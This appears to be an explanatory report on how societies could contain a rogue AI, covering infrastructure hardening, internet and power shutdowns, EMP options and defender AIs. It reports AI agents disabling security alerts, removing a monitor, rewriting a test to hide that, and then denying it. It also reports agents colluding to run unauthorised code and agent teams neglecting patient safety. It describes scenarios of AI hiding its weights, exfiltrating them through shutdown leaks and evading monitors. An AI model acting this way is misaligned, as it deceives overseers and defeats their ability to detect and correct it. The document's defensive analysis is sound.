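Without identifying an AI that has spread, banks and job platforms could still slow its growth. In the earlier example of copies that reinvest their earnings, the population grows by 6.7% a day. If platforms held every new worker's pay for 30 days, each dollar would buy new copies a month later. The daily growth rate g would then satisfy

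g = 0.067 / (1 + g)³⁰

which gives about 2.9%. The population would take about 25 days to double instead of 11, and defenders could shrink it by removing 3% of the copies a day instead of 7%.

This delay would hurt honest workers, many of whom can't wait a month for their pay. Platforms could release money early to anyone who proves their identity in person, which is easy for most people but harder for an AI. The AI could still use stolen accounts, pay people to lend it their accounts, or work for cryptocurrency, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

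Checks also need to cover an AI that hires people. A job platform could require a legally responsible person behind every client and tell workers whether they are dealing with an AI agent. A bank could let a customer's agent pay familiar shops freely but ask the customer to approve the first payment to anyone new. But neither check would catch a person who willingly acted as the AI's front and approved everything.

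It makes more sense to monitor the few things that could give a rogue AI a decisive advantage than to examine every payment in the world. Examining every payment would be expensive and would give governments and banks a detailed record of people's lives. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring equipment for genetic engineering, because many disaster scenarios involve an engineered pathogen. Sellers of this equipment can check each buyer thoroughly, which would be impossible for a supermarket.

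### Food, medicine and masks

A pathogen would be an especially useful weapon for a rogue AI because it would make people ill without damaging computers. Power stations and waterworks can't run for long if their operators are sick or afraid to come to work. If a country of 10 million people had 500,000 essential workers, giving each of them a $30 reusable respirator would cost $15 million, plus spare filters. Respirators work against many airborne diseases, so the country could buy them before knowing which one it would face.

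Food may be the easiest supply to secure. Gruetzemacher points out that researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he knows of no state that has acted on their findings. About 0.6 kg of wheat provides 2,000 calories, so a month's supply for 10 million people at that daily ration would weigh 180,000 tonnes. It would cost $54 million at $300 a tonne, not including storage. People would also need to mill, distribute and cook the wheat, perhaps without working payment systems.

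Water is harder to store. At three litres each a day for drinking alone, the same population would need 900,000 tonnes for a month, so backup power and manual valves at the waterworks are more practical than stockpiling. Some medicines keep for years as tablets, but insulin needs refrigeration and therefore electricity. Gruetzemacher also worries about natural gas in cold countries in winter.

The essential supply that runs out first determines how long people can hold out. If a city has food for 30 days but its hospitals have fuel for four, leaders will face pressure to restore the power after four days, even if nobody has neutralised the AI. More fuel would let the city hold out longer, but more food would not.

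These preparations are useful even if no AI ever goes rogue. Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that frequent AI accidents could cancel out much of what a country gains from AI, so countries that recover well may overtake those that adopted it first. He draws on earlier civil defence, in which households, companies and local governments prepared alongside national governments. If households keep two weeks of food, the government has less to deliver during the most chaotic days.

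### Can hardening ever be complete?

The main objection to these measures is that defenders have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one gap. If a country has 500 waterworks and an AI has a 0.5% chance of breaking into each, the chance that it fails to break into any of them is about 8%. The country would also need to protect old equipment, small suppliers and staff who can be tricked. Replacing cryptography alone may take until 2035, and a fast-improving AI may not leave that much time.

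Gruetzemacher replies that hardening is worthwhile even if it is incomplete. He aims to reduce the number of scenarios in which people could never regain control, so that in as many as possible they still could, even if with extreme losses. Experts would list the conditions that keep recovery possible, such as the two rules for power systems and robots, and engineers would implement the easiest first. The added uncertainty might also deter an AI planning a takeover.

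The waterworks example supports this reply if the sites are independent. The AI would break into two or three of the 500 on average, which would be terrible for those towns but survivable for the country. If all 500 used the same remote-control service, one break-in could disable them all. Jackson makes a similar point with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Separating systems may therefore be worth more than making each one slightly harder to enter.

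But the reply is weaker if the list of conditions is incomplete, and nobody has written a complete one. Gruetzemacher admits that his examples need much more technical detail, that it is unclear which organisation could manage such an effort, and that many of the measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide. An AI could, for example, use robots from a country that didn't require permission checks. He also warns governments against designing protection only with human attackers in mind.

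### Protection in the three situations

Most of these measures would work immediately in an attack but take a long time to install. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Resource it affects | Possible effect | Time to install | Main cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls, one-way links | Energy, factories | Prevents remote takeover of the protected equipment | Months to years per site | More staff on site |
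| Robot permissions | Robots | Stops seized robots within one renewal period | Years | Honest robots stop if the service fails |
| Software proofs | Networks, information | Removes certain flaws from the covered code | Months for small libraries | Developers' time |
| New cryptography | Networks, money | Closes the known weaknesses | Until 2027 for the quickest, 2035 for the slowest | Replacing old equipment |
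| Pay delays and identity checks | Money, human helpers | Cuts growth from 6.7% to 2.9% a day in the example | Months | Later pay, less privacy |
| Stocks of food, medicine and respirators | Human helpers, time | Keeps people working until the shortest supply runs out | Months | Purchase and storage |

The most valuable software to harden against a confined AI is the small amount that sits between the AI and the internet. A simpler gateway with proven code might have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandbox.

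If an AI has spread, pay delays and robot permissions are more useful, because they work on copies that nobody has found.

Access controls offer the least protection against an entrenched AI, because people may already have given it access for its work. A water company that has given an AI this access needs staff who can still run the pumps by hand, and enough food and medicine nearby for them to keep coming to work.

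## What would shutting down the internet or the power grid achieve?

If people can't keep a rogue AI out of the networks and power supplies it uses, they could switch those systems off. People need them too, so both sides would lose resources. If people lose a share h of what they can use and the AI loses a share a, then

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − h) / (1 − a)

The ratio rises only if a is larger than h, meaning that the AI loses proportionally more.

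Suppose people again start with 100 units of usable resources and an AI with 5, a lead of 20 to 1. The AI rents servers in many countries, and its copies need the internet to earn money and work together. When the links between countries are closed, people lose 30% of their resources and the AI loses 80%. That leaves people with 70 units and the AI with 1, a lead of 70 to 1.

Now suppose the AI runs in a few buildings with their own solar panels and batteries. Cutting the country's power takes away 60% of people's resources but only 20% of the AI's. People's lead falls to 40 to 4, or 10 to 1.

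In both examples people lose far more units than the AI does, which makes the first shutdown look worse than it is. But the ratio leaves out suffering that doesn't affect the conflict, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stops, so a shutdown that improves the ratio may still do more harm than the AI would have done.

### From one building to the whole grid

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they restrict.

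| Class | Reach | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating a system | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| 1 | Parts of important infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power | Separating national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown | Stopping power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

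He expects a sudden jump after Class 0. An AI that has left one data centre has probably gone to many, so closing two or three is unlikely to be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that stopping one part of a distributed system stops the whole system only if the rest depends on that part or people can stop the rest too.

Class 1 measures work only if the AI relies on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, which may not be true of an AI that has moved to home computers. Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water.

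### Circuit-breakers and escalation

People could lose control of AI by accident, without any AI trying to defeat them. For instance, trading agents might compete so quickly that they drain a market before a person can step in. Separating the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such cases, which he compares to stock-market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns.

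US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. A pause gives investors time to think, but it doesn't remove their reasons for selling. On 16 March 2020 trading paused almost as soon as it began, and the index still ended the day 12% down.

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction within seconds. This fits Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken circuit-breaker should leave the system disconnected. But the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. Similarly, if an AI runs something that can't safely be left alone,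 an emergency stop for the AI needs a plan for managing that system after the shutdown.

Circuit-breakers are less suitable against an AI that resists, because it could learn the thresholds and stay below them, or trip the breakers on purpose to cause chaos. For such an AI, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, an idea from nuclear strategy. People choose increasingly severe measures, each of which needs approval from a higher authority, and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

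Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers mostly unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be a catastrophe. The earlier formula for automatic stops supports this. If an unnecessary national power cut would cost $100 billion and waiting to check would let the AI do another $10 billion of damage, the system should act only if it is more than 91% sure. He allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases in which people can no longer give the order themselves.

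### Could anyone switch off the internet?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. The options it covers are an internet shutdown, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and AI tools for fighting the rogue AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

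The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so it has no main switch. A small group of backbone companies connects the other networks, and if all of these companies withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would need to control nearly all of them at the same time, but most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes an official list. Monitoring systems might also reverse such a large change automatically. Even if they didn't, a capable AI might find routes through smaller or private networks.

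Name servers, which translate memorable names into numerical addresses, would be easier for the US to reach. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world, and many other servers store recent answers, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could avoid the problem by keeping its own list of numerical addresses, but most people could not, so this measure might well lower the ratio.

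The physical connections are the hardest to cut. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 submarine cables, including planned ones. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellites, links within countries and private connections between large companies would remain. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it impossible to do quickly enough to help.

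Cable failures support his view. When two cables under the Baltic Sea broke in November 2024, networks quickly rerouted traffic. Researchers at RIPE Labs detected no significant data loss, although 20% to 30% of the paths they measured became slightly slower, according to *EnergyNet Explained* (2025).

Bitcoin's network is a rough stand-in for an AI that has spread, because it runs on thousands of computers in about 90 countries and has no centre. In *Bitcoin Under Stress*, Wu and Neumueller (2026) simulated cable failures using 11 years of data. When cable links between countries failed at random, 72% to 92% of them had to fail before more than 10% of the computers with known locations lost contact. Removing 20% of the links was enough when the most important ones went first.

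Removing the five networks that hosted the most Bitcoin computers had a similar effect. Governments might be able to do that with legal orders instead of cutting cables. But 64% of Bitcoin's computers use Tor, an anonymity network that hides their location, and most of these would probably have stayed connected. An AI could run undetected in fewer places than Bitcoin can, because it needs much more powerful computers.

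Disconnecting a server also doesn't stop a copy of an AI from running on it, though the copy can't easily earn money or send itself elsewhere. In the earlier example of copies that sell their work online, a complete internet shutdown would reduce their growth from 6.7% a day to zero. If defenders kept removing 5% of the copies a day, the population would halve in two weeks. But the defenders would have to search without the internet too. If that reduced their removals to 1% a day, halving the population would take ten weeks.

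### How Iran disconnected itself

A government can disconnect its country from the internet much faster than anyone could disconnect the world. Iran did so twice in 2026, first in January during mass protests and again after the United States and Israel attacked it. The January shutdown coincided with a crackdown in which thousands of people died, so Iran shows that a national shutdown is technically possible and that a government can badly misuse it.

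On 8 January, the Iranian authorities started filtering traffic at the two main gateways that connect the country to the global internet. Within about two and a quarter hours, traffic there had almost stopped, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The second shutdown began on 28 February and lasted 2,093 hours (87 days), according to *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (Dovhaniuk, 2026).

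Iran could stay offline for so long partly because it had built a separate domestic network. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) describes how this network keeps government and critical services working when the international links are closed. Such a network makes h smaller in the formula for the new ratio, because people lose less. It would also let an AI already inside the country keep spreading between domestic machines.

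The second shutdown cut off more than 99% of the country, but some approved SIM cards still worked and activists smuggled in satellite terminals, according to The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026). Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) found that traffic during the second shutdown was far higher than in January and kept growing as the government gave access to more of the people and companies it favoured.

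Small leaks matter more against an AI than against protesters. Suppose a country normally exchanges 1,000 gigabits a second with the rest of the world, and a shutdown blocks 99% of that. An AI that captured just 1% of the remaining traffic would have 100 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte of model weights abroad in 22 hours. Short messages between copies of the AI would need almost no bandwidth. A government fighting an AI would therefore have to monitor its approved connections closely to keep the AI from using them.

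Money may also get through a shutdown. Bitcoin activity in Iran rose from about 20% of its normal level at the start of the second shutdown to more than 75% by the end, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). The figures don't show who made the transactions or what they were for, so they are only weak evidence that people found ways around the shutdown.

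In the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026), a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimates that the internet shutdown cost $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large. Over 87 days, direct and indirect losses together would come to roughly $8 billion to $10 billion. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. The harm could be much greater in a country that has no domestic network to fall back on and whose hospitals, banks and power companies rely on foreign online services.

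### Cutting the power

A power cut harms people before it shuts down data centres. When Spain and Portugal lost all grid electricity on 28 April 2025, data centres switched to backup power and kept running, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. Grid power returned after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The industry standard requires data centres to store enough fuel for 12 hours, so a Spanish data centre with only that much would have lost power for the last four hours unless it received more fuel.

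An AI in a data centre might lose nothing during the first 12 hours of a blackout, while people lost trains, shops and much of their phone service. In a hypothetical case, the AI also has a small hidden site with solar panels.

| Time after the cut | People's resources | AI's resources | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 5 | 12 to 1 |
| 13 hours, generators empty | 50 | 0.5 | 100 to 1 |
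| 10 days, food and water short | 10 | 0.5 | 20 to 1 |

The power cut makes things worse for half a day, then gives people a large advantage that shrinks as their supplies run out. If they have not found the hidden site by then, they end up with the same ratio as before and a country in ruins. Sending staff to switch off the data centres' generators would bring the advantage sooner. If people know which data centres to visit, they can leave the power on in the rest of the country.

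It may also be difficult to limit a power cut to the intended area. In November 2006, the planned switch-off of one high-voltage line in northern Germany overloaded neighbouring lines. Half an hour later, a chain of failures split the continental European grid into three parts within 15 seconds. Engineers would need to work out in advance which regions they could safely separate, and make sure that nuclear plants there had enough fuel for their backup generators to keep the reactors cool.

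Barnett and colleagues say partial grid shutdowns deserve research as one of the last resorts against an AI that has spread to personal computers. They say it is unclear whether shutting down such an AI is technically feasible. Laptops have batteries, for example, and some houses have solar panels.

### Nuclear explosions in space

Barnett and colleagues also list weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. The largest pulses would come from nuclear warheads exploding in space, and would create sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, such a pulse would produce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, which could destroy small components.

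Vermeer considers this option because a single country could carry it out alone and affect the whole world. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and beyond a certain size a bigger bomb barely increases the peak strength. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so strong coverage of a tenth of it would require

0.10 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

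Covering just the 48 contiguous US states would take 50 to 100.

Even that might not destroy the AI's chips. A metal-clad building with no windows reduces the field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts in the example to 50. Concrete and masonry also help, and large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power lines are more exposed than the circuits inside a server. The pulse could therefore wreck the grid that people depend on and leave many of the AI's chips intact. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might then recover faster than people did. Nobody can be sure how much damage the pulse would do without setting off a weapon.

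Other governments might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war, or retaliate because their own infrastructure had been destroyed. If each of the eight other nuclear-armed states independently had a 5% chance of striking back, the chance that at least one did would be about a third. Advance warning and agreement could lower that risk, but then the United States would no longer be acting alone.

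The plan makes sense only if the pulses would destroy enough electronics, enough weapons are available, the damage would be worse for the AI than for people, and no one could retaliate on a large scale. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. People who know where the AI is running can cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the pulses would reach it.

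### Comparing the shutdowns

| Measure | Resource the AI loses | How much | How fast | Where it might help | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting one country | Networks, money | Nearly all foreign traffic, apart from leaks | Hours, if prepared | Keeping a spread AI out, or in | Lost trade, work and contact with relatives |
| Disrupting the global internet | Networks, money | Much of the traffic, probably not all | About a day for name servers; far longer for cables | A spread AI that earns money online | Failing payments, deliveries and public services |
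| Cutting a region's power | Energy, compute | Everything there without its own supply | At once for homes; 12 hours or more for data centres | A spread AI whose machines nobody can locate | Loss of water, heating and medical care |
| Nuclear pulses | Energy, compute | Unknown | Quickly, if the weapons are ready | Almost nowhere | A ruined grid and possibly nuclear war |

Shutting down the internet or the power grid is not a sensible way to stop a confined AI, since cutting the power to one building would achieve more with far less disruption. An entrenched AI is a harder case, because shutting down a region's power would stop the AI there but also disable the manual backups that people need to live without the AI, unless those backups have their own electricity.

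### Turning everything back on

Like a kill switch, these shutdowns only contain an AI. Vermeer stresses that every way of shutting down the internet leaves the AI's copies in place, so people would need another way to remove them.

In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI splits its weights among many people's home devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that life is returning to normal, the program reassembles the AI, which now knows why its first attempt failed. If the people in charge had restored every service at once, they would have to start again with fewer supplies and less public patience.

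Finding every complete hidden copy of the AI would be very difficult. If 1,000 devices each held one and a search had a 99% chance of finding each copy, it would miss about ten. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the search would need a 99.995% chance of finding each one.

A copy split into pieces is more fragile. If an AI divided its weights among 100 devices and kept no spares, losing one piece would damage the copy. A search that found only one device in ten would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing all 100. To be safe, the AI would have to store many copies of every piece, which would give people more chances to notice.

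The surest solution is to leave some restrictions in place permanently or to replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival, since a hidden AI would give them no sign that it was still there. People could also swap one restriction for another by disconnecting the networks before restoring the power, so that water pumps and refrigerators worked again while any surviving copies of the AI stayed isolated.

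He also recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until checks are complete. Reconnecting one region at a time would limit the damage from a mistake. If a country had 20 equal regions and the AI reappeared in the first one reconnected, officials would have to disconnect only 5% of the country again.

Recovery can begin before neutralisation is complete, but it will be slower and more painful. Gruetzemacher prioritises government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. These depend on one another, since a food warehouse with electricity still needs drivers, fuel and a way to pay for both. Engineers may therefore need paper records and radios to restart systems they normally manage online.

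A recovery should be judged on more than its speed. Gruetzemacher warns against a recovery that restores services but concentrates power in a few hands or makes it harder to respond to the next incident. For example, a government that had taken emergency control of every network might be reluctant to give it up.

Reconnecting people also doesn't immediately restore their earlier internet use or online work. On the day after Iran began to lift its second shutdown, connectivity was back to 86% of its level before the cutoff, but traffic to only about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some people who had earned their living online had already changed jobs or sold their equipment.

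## Can other AI systems be used to defeat a rogue one?

Using other AI systems against a rogue AI adds to the human side's resources, whereas shutting down networks or power takes resources from both sides. These systems may be the largest addition because they supply the intelligence and speed that people lack. A single copy running at the 50-fold thinking speed that AI 2027 projects could do more than a week's work during an hour-long meeting of officials.

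Defenders can also run their AI openly, while a rogue AI has to rent or steal chips without attracting attention. If defenders used 2% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, those 320,000 could run about 4.7 million human-equivalent workers by Epoch AI's ratio. A rogue AI that had spread to 13,000 chips could run about 190,000. The defenders' AI might be less capable than the rogue, but weak chess players have beaten far stronger programs when given enough extra material. The gap in skill between the two AIs would also be smaller than the gap between the rogue and people without AI help.

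### The strategy-stealing assumption

If AI can work for people as well as against them, the side with more resources should have the advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined what would have to be true for this to follow. The argument, which came from the researcher Jessica Taylor, has five steps:

1. People control 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI controls 1%.
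2. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI.
3. Whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, each group has one that works about as well.
4. Equal resources and equally good strategies produce equal results on average.
5. The 99 groups can therefore expect to end up with 99% of the influence.

Step 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence also has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for.

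The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. The second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could use it too, and an extra move never hurts. This proves that the first player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw, but it doesn't show what that strategy is, and people facing a rogue AI would still have to find their own.

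The conclusion also holds only on average. If the conflict leaves a single winner, an expected share of 99% could mean a 1% chance of losing everything. The 99 groups would face a lower risk if they fought the AI together.

Christiano lists exceptions, including these:

- People may fail to build AI that is as capable as the rogue and also on their side.
- People need food, air and a habitable planet, so an AI can threaten them in ways they cannot threaten it.
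- An AI may be better at persuading people than they are at persuading it.
- An AI may take risks with everyone's survival that people would refuse to take.
- AI systems may find it easier to act together than human groups do.
- People want things other than influence over the distant future.

These differ greatly in importance. If people put only half their resources into the contest, the AI's expected share rises from 1% to about 2%, but step 3 fails completely if people have no capable AI that works for them.

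In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users also has to go along with their mistakes, so it will do worse than one that doesn't defer. People may not understand the subtle strategies they need to copy. Christiano replied that users can give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the methods to the AI. That answers part of the objection, but the more people leave to an AI, the less they can check.

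A hidden first strike is another problem. In principle, people could copy the plan by destroying the AI with overwhelming force, but they may not know the AI exists, while it knows about them. Suppose a surprise attack would succeed half the time if nobody noticed the preparations. To keep the AI's chance of success to 1%, people would have to discover and stop 98% of such plots. If the exceptions for human fragility and risk-taking already cover this case, then they cover one of the strategies a rogue AI would be most likely to choose.

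### AI in defence so far

Hugging Face used AI against misbehaving agents in its response to the July 2026 breach. After its AI system flagged the intrusion, the company had other AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says its agents reconstructed the attack in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. However, a rogue AI can download the same model and practise against it.

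AI is also very good at finding software flaws that a rogue AI could exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within about six weeks. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

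Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings by early November, but only 217 were marked as fixed. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. These figures understate the project's results because the record covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

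Other figures suggest the same imbalance. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. Many flaws therefore stay unpatched for weeks after attackers can exploit them.

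Quick fixes can also be faulty. The share of open-source fixes that people later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). A partial fix also helps attackers, since it shows them where the weak code is.

The number of flaws overstates the danger, though, because only a small fraction are urgent. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total. But in June Help Net Security reported that the work of patching urgent flaws had stayed flat. Using AI to pick out the urgent flaws might help more than using it to find another 10,000.

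People are the bottleneck because they still check reports, approve fixes and install them. If people do a share f of the work and AI does the rest k times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If people do 20% of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the whole job gets only 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. Machine-checked proofs could replace some human review, but a rogue AI needs no human review.

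### Programs that compete with a rogue AI or hunt it

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool that could fight a rogue AI without the delays that human involvement causes. Both would spread from machine to machine, as the rogue AI would.

"Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, are programs that would use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. They would break into machines and fill them with useless calculations, adapting as the rogue tried to remove them. If a rogue AI ran on 10,000 hijacked computers and the vermin took 80% of the computing power on each, the AI would have the equivalent of 2,000 left. But if they took the same share of every computer in the world, the ratio between the two sides' computing power would not change, so the vermin would have to stay out of the defenders' own data centres.

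AI systems deployed against a rogue AI would ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

"Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The main advantage is speed. Palisade's simulated AI doubled every 53 minutes, so defenders would have to remove half of all copies in that time just to keep the number steady, which only software could do. Vermeer suggests using such tools before restricting the internet, which makes sense because they need the same connections as the rogue AI.

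A crude precedent is Welchia, a worm that spread in August 2003 to computers infected by another worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but before then its traffic overloaded many networks, including the US Navy's intranet. Unlike Blaster, a rogue AI would resist removal and change its methods.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work than nuclear pulses or a global internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. It is reasonable to assume defenders could build a tool that could break into machines, because the rogue AI would already have shown that AI can do it. It is much less clear that this tool could beat an adaptable opponent, particularly one that had secured the machines it had taken.

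### The control dilemma

An AI used to defeat a rogue one must be capable enough to win and stay under human control. Vermeer warns that these requirements may conflict. The AI may lose if it has to wait for permission and the rogue doesn't, but if it is given enough freedom to win, it may go rogue too.

Suppose an AI sent to defeat the rogue one has a 40% chance of winning and a 1% chance of escaping control if it is restrained, and an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of escaping if it is not. If these chances are independent, the AI wins and stays under control about 40% of the time when restrained and 64% of the time when unrestrained.

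Defenders may be able to make up the difference with computing power. As Vermeer points out, they could give a hunter whole data centres, while the rogue would have to gather resources from scattered devices and get past the defences on each one. If the extra computing power raised the restrained hunter's chance of winning to 70%, the hunter would win and stay under control 69% of the time, making it the better choice. This works only if more computing power makes the hunter more capable in practice.

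The numbers also don't cover what happens after a failure. A hunter that went rogue would start with the data centres people had given it, so it could be much more dangerous than the AI it replaced.

Some restraints may have few drawbacks. After the July breach, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure when given the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model under those restraints would still make a good hunter, since a hunter has to break into machines.

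### Defenders that weaken the defences

Even ordinary defensive work gives an AI access to the systems that keep AI under control. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

On 3 October a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and it decided that this also applied to automatic alerts to the security team. The monitor kept recording problems, but the alerts stopped reaching people.

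Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was changing a program to match another one. The other program had no monitor, so the agent removed the monitor from the one it was changing. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked, the agent denied having removed anything.

OpenAI's Marcus Williams explained that the agents had changed code they were editing and had not disabled their own monitors, contrary to some headlines, according to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026). This makes the cases less alarming as evidence of rebellion, but they are still a serious warning about AI defenders, which would routinely edit this kind of code.

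The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company does not know whether its agents follow instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Either way, a defending AI should not have access to the alarms that people rely on to supervise it.

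### Teams of agents

A large defence would need many agents working together, and a team can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

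| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |

The best model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest, 3 points, when building a news recommender. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

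The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, but much less of it in the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on tasks unrelated to rogue AI. Still, a defence could easily fail in the same way, with one agent finding a copy of the rogue AI and assuming another will remove it.

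### When the defenders fail together

Copies of the rogue AI would make the worst defenders. They may share its blind spots or its goals, and the rogue AI can test an attack on itself before using it on them.

Suppose people have 100 units of usable resources, 60 of which are AI systems, and a rogue AI has 1. If all of those AI systems joined the rogue AI, people would lose their lead, with 40 units against its 61.

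The agents in the Hugging Face breach show how this might begin. OpenAI found that agents with separate tasks pooled their work and adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so using a different model doesn't guarantee that agents won't cooperate in this way.

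But some agents refused to join in, and some even acted to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model sometimes make different choices because they see different information and work on different tasks.

Using several models helps to the extent that their weaknesses differ. Let p be the chance that one monitor misses a rogue AI or sides with it, and n the number of monitors. If there is a chance c that they all share the same weakness, so that they succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, then

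chance that all fail = c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

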